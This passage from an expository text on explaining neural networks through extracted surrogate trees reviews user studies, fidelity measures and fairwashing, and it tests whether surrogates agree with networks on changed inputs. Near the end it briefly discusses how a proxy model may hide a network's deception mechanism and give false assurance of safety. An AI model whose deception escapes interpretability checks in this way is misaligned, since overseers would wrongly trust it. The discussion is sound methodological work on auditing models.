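One reader found a probable flaw in the forest. The tree classified certain patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had any of several diagnoses unrelated to diabetes. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and might have received advice on reducing their risk. The forest and the data both showed the same pattern. A hospital using the forest to choose patients for preventive care might therefore pass over people who needed it.

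*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a shorter account of the same method, gives more examples of what researchers can find by reading the trees. In one, Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and wrongly included the time until it returned as a feature. This feature appeared in all ten of the seven-node trees they extracted and was at the top of six.

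In another experiment, five of the neural networks that classified wines by origin had an F1 of at least 0.955, and the others had at most 0.741. The presence of the feature "chlorides" in a network's extracted tree almost perfectly identified the weak networks.

A feature's absence from an extracted tree is weaker evidence about the original model than its presence. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from ten forests that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale, and gender appeared in seven of the trees. In those seven forests, average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points. In the other three, they still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points, so gender's absence from the trees did not mean that it made no difference.

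In all these cases, the readers were experts, and some already knew what the problem was. The examples show that extracted trees can reveal flaws, but not how often other people would notice those flaws, or whether they would notice them without a tree.

### Rules for single outputs

The test of *Anchors* rules described earlier is a forward simulation test in which each extracted rule explains one output. The students first looked at ten of the model's predictions and tried to predict ten new ones. They repeated the task after seeing one explanation and again after seeing a second. Each student saw rules for one data set and LIME's feature weights for the other.

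Ribeiro and colleagues let the students answer "I don't know", so their figures do not show how well each group would do on all inputs. We can get a rough idea by supposing that a coin toss replaces every "I don't know":

| Explanations seen | Income: correct | Re-arrest: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 71% |
| One from LIME | 66% | 77% |
| One rule | 72% | 62% |
| Two from LIME | 81% | 64% |
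| Two rules | 73% | 71% |

On this estimate, rules do better than LIME in two comparisons and worse in the other two. On the re-arrest data, they are no better than having no explanation. The estimate is too low for rules, since people forced to answer would probably do better than chance. It also leaves out the value of knowing when not to answer, so researchers should report both figures.

The gains were clearest for a system that answers questions about pictures. With no explanation, students made predictions for 40% of the questions about one picture and 31% for another, and were right in 62% and 68% of those cases. After seeing one rule, they made predictions slightly less often (32% and 27%), but were right in 93% and 99% of cases. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because the round without explanations always came first. But practice does not explain why LIME users were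 right in only 58% and 76% of cases at the same stage.

Hase and Bansal tested the same kind of rule with stricter controls and found much less benefit. Their neural networks classified film reviews as positive or negative and people as earning more or less than $50,000. Undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics gave 2,166 answers in 39 test sessions, and each session covered one of five explanation methods. In the forward simulation test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.

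The table gives the change in the percentage of correct predictions after people saw explanations, with the margin of a 95% interval. Prototype explanations show a similar known case and the features that make it similar.

| | *Anchors* rules | LIME | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 |
| Counterfactual simulation | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
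| Film reviews, both tests | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Income, both tests | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |

Only LIME on the income data and prototypes in counterfactual simulation showed statistically significant changes. With five methods and four rows, there were 20 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for rules is inconclusive, because the margins of error include both a ten-point gain and no gain. The design could also slightly overstate the benefit of every method in the forward test, because people studied the 16 examples a second time and might have improved even without explanations.

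One film review shows why rules may be of limited help with counterfactual questions. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the rule for this output had a single condition, the presence of the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", among other changes, so the rule no longer applied and gave people no basis for predicting the new output, which was negative. Such rules state sufficient conditions for an output, but predicting the effect of a change often requires knowing which conditions are necessary.

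The exact rule "yes if x1 exceeds 0.7" for the two-input network has the same limitation. If x1 falls from 0.8 to 0.65, the output depends on x2, which the rule does not include. A reader can find the output from a complete tree such as C, an advantage of whole surrogates that neither experiment tested.

### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

If people could see the model itself, fidelity would be 100% and P would equal r. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this situation with linear models instead of extracted surrogates. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

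The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions on nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even the groups that saw no weights. This is direct evidence that a model's size affects how well people can simulate it, and that a large transparent model can be harder to predict than one whose workings are hidden.

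Better simulation did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. Every group adjusted the model's predictions, though they would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted them.

The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

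The later experiments suggest that people who saw the weights overlooked the unusual layout because they had too much to read. The gap essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights made better corrections in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model, but that experiment also changed the training and the order of the apartments.

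A reader tracing a path through a tree may run a similar risk. After finding that x1 exceeds 0.7, a reader of surrogate B has no reason to look at x2, even if x2 is unusual enough to cast doubt on the network's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test trees, but their result shows that people can simulate a model accurately and still miss its errors.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

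People have to study the explanation in a simulation test, but they can ignore it when making a real decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, though not with extracted rules or trees. Participants judged from 24 photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it recognised.

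In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people gave their own answer. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, and the rest saw either the recommendation alone or nothing from the AI.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Own decision, AI right: correct | 78% | 81% |
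| Own decision, AI wrong: correct | 63% | 48% |
| Own decision: trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |

The prediction task results did not indicate that similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes. Trust was also an unreliable guide. People trusted similar meals more when they predicted the AI, but when they made decisions they trusted ingredient lists more, even though these left them more exposed to errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

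The difference in overall accuracy was small because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals. Weighting the figures by how often the AI was right or wrong gives about 74% correct for similar meals and 73% for ingredient lists. Explanations raised accuracy from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%, but people would have done as well by always accepting the AI's answer.

The study shows that a simulation test can miss a difference that matters in decisions. With only one subject and two kinds of explanation, it cannot show how often this happens. A fair test for surrogates would give the same trees to people in both tasks.

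### Newer studies

Recent experiments use similar designs, mostly with other kinds of explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies how correct the explanations of a time-series classifier are, then counts how many of 20 outputs each participant predicts correctly. It also asks participants to describe the pattern the classifier uses, which could identify people who predict well but can't state a rule. A version for surrogates would compare trees of equal size but different fidelity.

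*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adapts the before-and-after design of Hase and Bansal to explanations that language models give of their own answers. It uses both people and language models as predictors. *ConSim* (2025) replaces the human predictor with a language model, which makes large experiments affordable.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can bypass the explanation. A model that can work out the likely output from the input alone will score well however poor the explanation is. A program can also follow a surrogate tree with a thousand leaves as easily as one with three, so its score would reflect fidelity but not whether people can read the tree.

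*ReShap* (2026) comes closer to measuring both fidelity and comprehension. It extracts decision trees from programs trained to play video games and reports how often each tree chooses the same action as the program. It then asks people four questions about one tree. The questions give values for three features, so they test whether people can follow the tree. The study also collects trust ratings and response times.

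### Which scores predict performance

The table relates each score to the tasks in these experiments and in the earlier ones on reading.

| Score | Reading the surrogate | Predicting the model | Detecting errors or deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Irrelevant by definition | Limits a perfect reader to F; no direct test with trees | Not tested |
| Size | Larger trees are generally slower and harder to use | Fewer visible features helped, in linear models | Eight visible features gave the least accurate price estimates |
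| Coverage and rule precision | Not tested separately | With rules, fewer answers but usually more precise ones | Not tested |
| People's ratings | Follow difficulty when people rate a question they have just answered | No relationship found | Favoured the explanation that left more errors uncorrected |

Size is a useful predictor of how easy a surrogate is to use only among surrogates in the same format. The 31-node diabetes tree was easier to use than a much shorter rule list, so counting nodes or lines would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

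It is also hard to tell from a rule's coverage how widely people will apply it. On the income data, the average rule covered at most about 10% of records, yet students who had seen one rule made predictions in 43% of cases. Either the rules they saw were unusually broad, or the students were also relying on the examples they had seen.

The evidence against using ratings as a substitute for tests of understanding is fairly strong. Hase and Bansal estimate that when a rating rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, the share of correct counterfactual predictions changes by between −3 and +5 percentage points. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations can raise trust.

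The largest gap concerns fidelity, the score that extraction papers report most often. None of these experiments tested how well people predict a neural network's outputs using trees of different fidelity and size extracted from that network. The values of r in the worked example are therefore assumptions, as is the claim that people can learn more from an 85% faithful tree than from a 98% faithful one.

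## Same answers, different reasons: how a faithful surrogate misleads

People read a surrogate to predict a network's outputs, but also to find out which features those outputs depend on. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lending network uses applicants' race. The regulator extracts a tree, sees that none of its tests mentions race, and reasons as follows:

1. The surrogate agrees with the network.
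2. The surrogate does not use feature z.
3. So the network does not use feature z.

The conclusion would follow if the surrogate agreed with the network on every possible input, because changing z alone never changes the surrogate's output and so could not change the network's. But a fidelity score only covers inputs from the evaluation distribution, and changing z alone can produce an input outside it. The argument therefore also has to assume that the surrogate and the network still agree when only z changes, which can be false even at 100% fidelity.

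Concluding that the network does use z because the surrogate does requires the same premise, and can go wrong for the same reason.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features, x1 and x2. The first follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero), and the second equals the first on every input that occurs. The model outputs 1 if x2 is at least zero, while the explanation outputs 1 if x1 is at least zero. Their outputs always match, so the explanation has a fidelity of 100%, even though it uses only x1 and the model uses only x2.

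To connect this with trust, they divide features into those users want a model to use, those they want it to leave out, and those they don't mind either way. They assume that people trust a model if its explanation is faithful enough, includes the wanted features and omits the unwanted ones. If x1 is wanted and x2 is unwanted, people will accept the explanation of a model they would have rejected if they had seen the model itself.

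Surrogate A is a similar case. It ignores x2, which matters as much to the two-input network as x1 does, and its fidelity is 100% on the diagonal but 76% on the whole square. The data do not even settle the direction of a feature's influence. For any number w, the rule

yes if w × x1 + (1 − w) × x2 exceeds 0.6

agrees with the network on the whole diagonal, because the left side equals the features' shared value. Setting w to 1 gives surrogate A, and setting it to 0 gives A's mirror image, which ignores x1. Setting w to 2 gives "yes if 2 × x1 − x2 exceeds 0.6", in which a high x2 counts against a yes. In the network, raising x2 can never turn a yes into a no.

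Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a second theorem for approximate relationships. It uses three rates of disagreement:

- e is the disagreement between the model and its best readable explanation.
- r is the disagreement between the model and the best alternative model that respects users' wishes about features.
- a is the extra disagreement that arises if an explanation of this alternative model must respect those wishes too.

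Some explanation then respects users' wishes and disagrees with the original model on at most e + 2r + a of the inputs. If e is 1%, r is 2% and a is 1%, its fidelity is at least 94%. r is low when other features together reveal the unwanted one, as postcodes can reveal race.

### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations affect people's decisions. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The model used 37 features to predict which defendants were "risky", meaning they would flee or commit another crime.

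The participants were 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first marked which features a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list to leave out, while earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court topped the list to use. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, applying one group of rules to African American defendants and another to everyone else, and used neither of the two wanted features. Its predictions were correct for 83.3% of defendants in the test set.

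In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
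| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Differences in fidelity cannot explain the results, because the students' trust was lowest with the highest-fidelity explanation. Their written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. They were willing to reject a model because of an explanation, but two of the explanations left out the information that would have led them to do so.

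The groups had only about ten people each. The first three percentages match 1 of 11, 1 of 10 and 7 of 10 students, which leaves ten for the last group. No whole number out of ten gives 88%, so one or two answers may be missing. The main result holds either way. About four in five students trusted the model when the explanation omitted race and gender, compared with one in ten when they could see that the model used them. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that adding wanted features increases trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani also report that the last explanation made students 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, but that ratio would have halved if one more of the students who saw the model had trusted it.

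We also can't tell from a single yes-or-no question how confident the students were, or what else they would have wanted to know before deploying the model. The "black box" was a rule set in the same format as the explanations, so the researchers could measure how far people trusted the model when they could see all of it. That would be impossible with a large neural network. But rules may imitate another rule set more easily than they imitate a network. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how often the model's output was "not risky", so we can't compare the three fidelities with that of a constant output.

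In a follow-up, the other six students could explore several explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. This suggests that exploring explanations helps, but with six people the 95% interval for the share who would trust the model runs from below 1% to 64%. Exploring also depends on users asking about the right feature. Race is an obvious one to ask about in a bail model, but a user might never think to ask whether a hospital's neural network relies on the type of scanner.

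Research on "fairwashing" examines how people can use explanations to make an unfair model appear fair.

### Equally faithful trees with different splits

Ordinary extraction can mislead by accident. When two features carry almost the same information, small differences in the sample can decide which one a tree-growing algorithm picks. Schaaf and colleagues note that choosing a different feature at one split can change the whole tree, because the later splits depend on that choice.

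Ramon and colleagues distinguish semantic stability, where surrogates extracted from different samples give the same outputs, from syntactic stability, where they use the same features. On the diagonal, A and its mirror image always give the same output but share no features.

To measure syntactic stability, Ramon and colleagues drew ten random samples from each training set and extracted a tree from each, keeping the classifier the same. For each of the 45 pairs of trees, they divided the number of features that both trees used by the number that at least one used.

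| What the classifier predicts | Fidelity | Average overlap in features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a news post is about atheism | 96.4% | 26.5% |
| Whether a tweet about an airline is positive | 90.5% | 33.1% |
| A Yahoo user's gender, from films viewed | 77.3% | 22.6% |
| A MovieLens user's gender, from films viewed (smaller data set) | 72.4% | 5.9% |

The trees for atheism had at most three levels of tests, so they used at most seven features. If two seven-feature trees share three features, they have an overlap of 3/11, or 27%. A reader who saw one of these trees would therefore see mostly different words from a reader who saw another, equally legitimate tree.

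Overlap exaggerates instability because it treats two words with nearly the same meaning as completely different features. It also rises when there are few features to choose from, even when trees choose them at random. With the features of a larger MovieLens data set combined into ten groups, the overlap was 75%, but two trees that each picked eight of the ten groups at random would overlap by about 67%. Reports of overlap, like reports of fidelity, should include the value expected by chance.

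Schaaf and colleagues measured consistency, one of the four criteria from 1995. They trained ten networks with the same settings but different random starting weights, extracted a tree from each, and counted the test inputs for which all ten trees predicted the same class. In one configuration for the mushroom data, fidelity rounded to 100% but consistency was only 52%. In one configuration for the hospital readmissions data, fidelity was 98% and consistency was 59%.

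The networks differed too, so these results do not show that extraction was unreliable. If every mushroom tree copied its network almost perfectly, the trees could disagree only where the networks did. The score is also strict. If each of ten trees departs from the usual answer on a different 5% of inputs, all ten agree on only half the inputs and consistency is 50%, although any two trees agree on 90%. To find out how much of a tree is arbitrary, researchers should keep the network fixed and repeat only the extraction, as Ramon and colleagues did.

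Even then, stability is only a partial check. If the trees differ from run to run, that is a reason not to attach much importance to the features in any one of them. But if they stay the same, that may be an artifact of the algorithm. For example, an algorithm that breaks ties by choosing the leftmost column would return surrogate A every time, even though A omits x2.

Ramon and colleagues list as an open issue that users normally see only one rule set, although others with similar fidelity and accuracy may exist. For example, the three explanations of the bail model all had fidelities between 97% and 99%. Showing people several equally faithful surrogates would reveal the ambiguity. Anyone who saw A next to its mirror image would realise that the data cannot show which feature the network uses.

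### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that people in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare should use models that are readable in the first place, rather than use surrogates to justify black-box models.

A surrogate with 90% fidelity misdescribes the model on a tenth of inputs, and users who don't know which tenth cannot trust either the surrogate or the model. Rudin argues that a surrogate with perfect fidelity could replace the model.

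A surrogate can match a model's outputs but be wrong about the features behind them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS scores. The surrogate used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A rule that predicts arrest because a person is black could match most of a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them.

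The third reason is that black boxes are often unnecessary. Rudin finds that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones on tables of data with meaningful features. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these items, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake.

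A surrogate can match its network everywhere, because exact rewritings exist. But the exact rewriting of a large network is usually too big to read, so in practice people still have to choose between a readable surrogate and an exact one. Users can sometimes find out where a surrogate fails. The leaf-by-leaf check of surrogate B, for example, traced all its errors to one leaf.

The claim about accuracy depends on the data. Craven and Shavlik's networks were 13.5 points more accurate than C4.5's trees on the heart-disease records, but Rudin objects to judging readable models by old tree-growing algorithms. One compromise is to use the extracted tree in place of the network. Trepan's heart-disease trees were only 2.7 points less accurate than the networks, and a hospital that used one could read the rules that produced its decisions. Ramon and colleagues also advise checking that a complex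 model beats a small tree or a short linear model before trying to explain it.

Rudin also proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would be worthwhile even for people who keep using them. As a summary, ProPublica's surrogate could show that scores differ between racial groups, which matters to anyone studying unequal treatment, whether or not COMPAS receives race as an input.

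### Replies to Rudin

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that doctors can benefit from such explanations even though they only approximate a model's reasoning. It compares them to human experts' explanations, which often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, and to idealised scientific models, which scientists learn from even though they are literally false. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions with the help of an AI system. Radiologists who saw maps of which parts of an X-ray influenced the system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the system alone. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

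That evidence concerns maps of individual images, so it does not show that extracted rules or trees would help in the same way. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations give users a functional understanding, meaning that users can predict how changes to the input will affect the output. This is a reasonable standard, but surrogate A fails it for changes to x2, despite its perfect fidelity. Their defence therefore works only for explanations that researchers have tested on changed inputs.

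*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) favours refining and validating post-hoc methods over abandoning them. It compares them with expert judgement, which is also prone to confirmation bias but which scientists have learned to use with safeguards. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, responds to Rudin's alternative of inherently interpretable models by quoting Jacovi and Goldberg, who say that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". The apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues support this, since people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake.

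Rudin's advice is most convincing for an organisation that is still choosing a model and can find a readable one of similar accuracy. It does not help someone who has to investigate a network already in use. The survey gives the example of legal proceedings, where a model may need explaining after the event. Investigators then need better evidence than a surrogate's agreement with the network on ordinary data.

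### Outputs, interventions and internal structure

A surrogate can agree with a network in three ways, and each requires a different test:

- **Observational agreement:** they give the same outputs on inputs that occur. Ordinary fidelity measures this.
- **Causal agreement:** their outputs change in the same way when someone changes the inputs.
- **Structural agreement:** the steps in the surrogate correspond to steps inside the network.

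Surrogate A has only observational agreement. The four-leaf tree from the discussion of size is exact, so it also responds correctly to every change in the inputs. But none of its tests, such as whether x1 exceeds 0.7, corresponds to anything inside the network, whose hidden units switch on at 0.5. Surrogate C's first tests do correspond to the hidden units.

Structural agreement matters to someone who wants to alter the network itself, for example by deleting a hidden unit. Causal agreement is enough to find out whether the network's output depends on race.

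### Changes to the inputs that expose surrogate A

To expose A, we have to change x2 while leaving x1 alone. The table shows how often various changes to the data alter the outputs of the network and of A:

| Change to the inputs | Network's outputs that change | A's outputs that change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x2 by 0.1 | 5% | 0% |
| Set x2 to 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Set x2 to its average, 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
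| Replace x2 with its value from a random record | 24% | 0% |
| Set x2 to 1 | 60% | 0% |
| Replace x1 with its value from a random record | 24% | 48% |
| Raise both x1 and x2 by 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

Every change to x2 alone shows that the network uses it, but how important x2 looks depends on the new value. Setting x2 to zero or to its average, a common way of "removing" a feature, would make it look fairly unimportant here. Replacing x1 at random changes A's output twice as often as the network's, which shows that A depends too heavily on x1. Raising both features together reveals nothing, because the changed inputs stay on the diagonal.

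The result also depends on the choice of record. Lowering x2 to 0.3 changes the network's output at x1 = 0.65, but at x1 = 0.8 no value of x2 changes it. An auditor who tested only a few high-scoring cases could therefore miss that the network uses x2.

We can use such tests to repair the argument about feature z. Suppose a surrogate ignores z, so its output is the same before and after z changes. If the network's output does change, the surrogate must be wrong on one of the two inputs. Therefore

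share of network outputs that change ≤ disagreement before the change + disagreement after it.

If a tree without race disagrees with a network on 1% of the original records and on 3% of the same records with race changed, then changing race alters at most 4% of the network's outputs. For A, when x2 is replaced at random, this limit is 0% + 24% = 24%, which is exactly how often the network's output changes. The repaired argument still doesn't cover features that stand in for race, such as postcode, because they stay the same when race is changed.

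People of different races live in the same street, so the changed inputs describe people who exist. The objection that such inputs never occur is therefore weak for features like race and postcode.

### Surrogate language models

Developers of many commercial language models let outsiders see outputs but not internal activity, so researchers often study open models and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this hope by comparing all three kinds of agreement across eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Unlike extracted trees, the surrogates in this study were not built to imitate the models they stand in for.

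The main test had 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, Chlenski and colleagues recorded a model's log-odds of answering yes, then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured how much the log-odds changed. They scored agreement between two models by r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if the two models' figures have an exact linear relationship and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

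| What they compared | Median r² between two models |
|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity: log-odds of answering yes | 0.72 |
| Attribution fidelity: change in log-odds when a sentence is removed | 0.45 |
| One kind of mechanistic fidelity: average attention to each part of the prompt | 0.90 |

The attention figure covers only the open models, because computing it requires access to their internal activity. Attribution fidelity was well above the 0.18 from shuffling the changes at random and well below the 0.91 or more from repeated measurements. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity dropped to 0.17, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.72.

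High attention fidelity did not help predict what a model's answer depended on. Between open models, one model's average attention to a sentence had a median r² of 0.005 with the effect of removing that sentence from another model's prompt. Two models can therefore attend to the same sentences and still respond differently when one of those sentences is removed.

Prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons between pairs of models, across seven test settings. However, part of this gap arises because good models tend to give the right answer. Suppose two models have log-odds of +3 when the right answer is yes and −3 when it is no, plus independent random noise with a variance of 3. If both answers are equally common, the r² between their log-odds is (9/12)² = 0.56, although their outputs are related only through the right answer. Chlenski and colleagues checked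 for this by analysing the two kinds of question separately. Prediction fidelity fell to 0.50 on questions whose right answer was yes and 0.41 on those whose right answer was no, while attribution fidelity was 0.43 on both. When they kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was clearly higher than prediction fidelity.

The study shows that a high score for outputs or internal activity does not guarantee a high score for responses to changed inputs, but it does not show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons. Removing sentences can create odd prompts, and the tests cover only questions with a few fixed answers. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 models because outsiders cannot obtain the probabilities the method needs.

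Averages also hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the sentence in a passage that most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for chance. For the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not predict when its explanation would also hold for GPT-4o. Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate on the kind of claim it will be used to support.

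### When the surrogate copies internal activity

Some surrogates imitate a network's internal activity as well as its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, discuss models that reconstruct this activity from more readable features. They use the term "proxy fidelity problem" for the risk that such a model reproduces the network's behaviour by a different method. The model may then contain mechanisms that the network lacks, or omit some that it has.

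Their example has the same form as the argument about feature z. Researchers look in a proxy of a network for a mechanism that produces deception, find none, and declare the original network safe. Barez and colleagues reply that the researchers have shown only that they did not find such a mechanism in the proxy.

One test they recommend is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the proposed description predicts the result. We can do this with the two-input network:

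1. At x1 = 0.65 and x2 = 0.3, the hidden units have values of 0.15 and 0. The sum is 0.15, so the output is no.
2. At x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.6, they have values of 0 and 0.1. The sum is 0.1, so the output is again no.
3. Copying the second unit's value from the second run into the first gives 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, so the output becomes yes.

We can predict this change from the description "add the amounts by which x1 and x2 exceed 0.5, and answer yes if the total is above 0.2", but not from surrogate A, because nothing in surrogate A corresponds to the second hidden unit.
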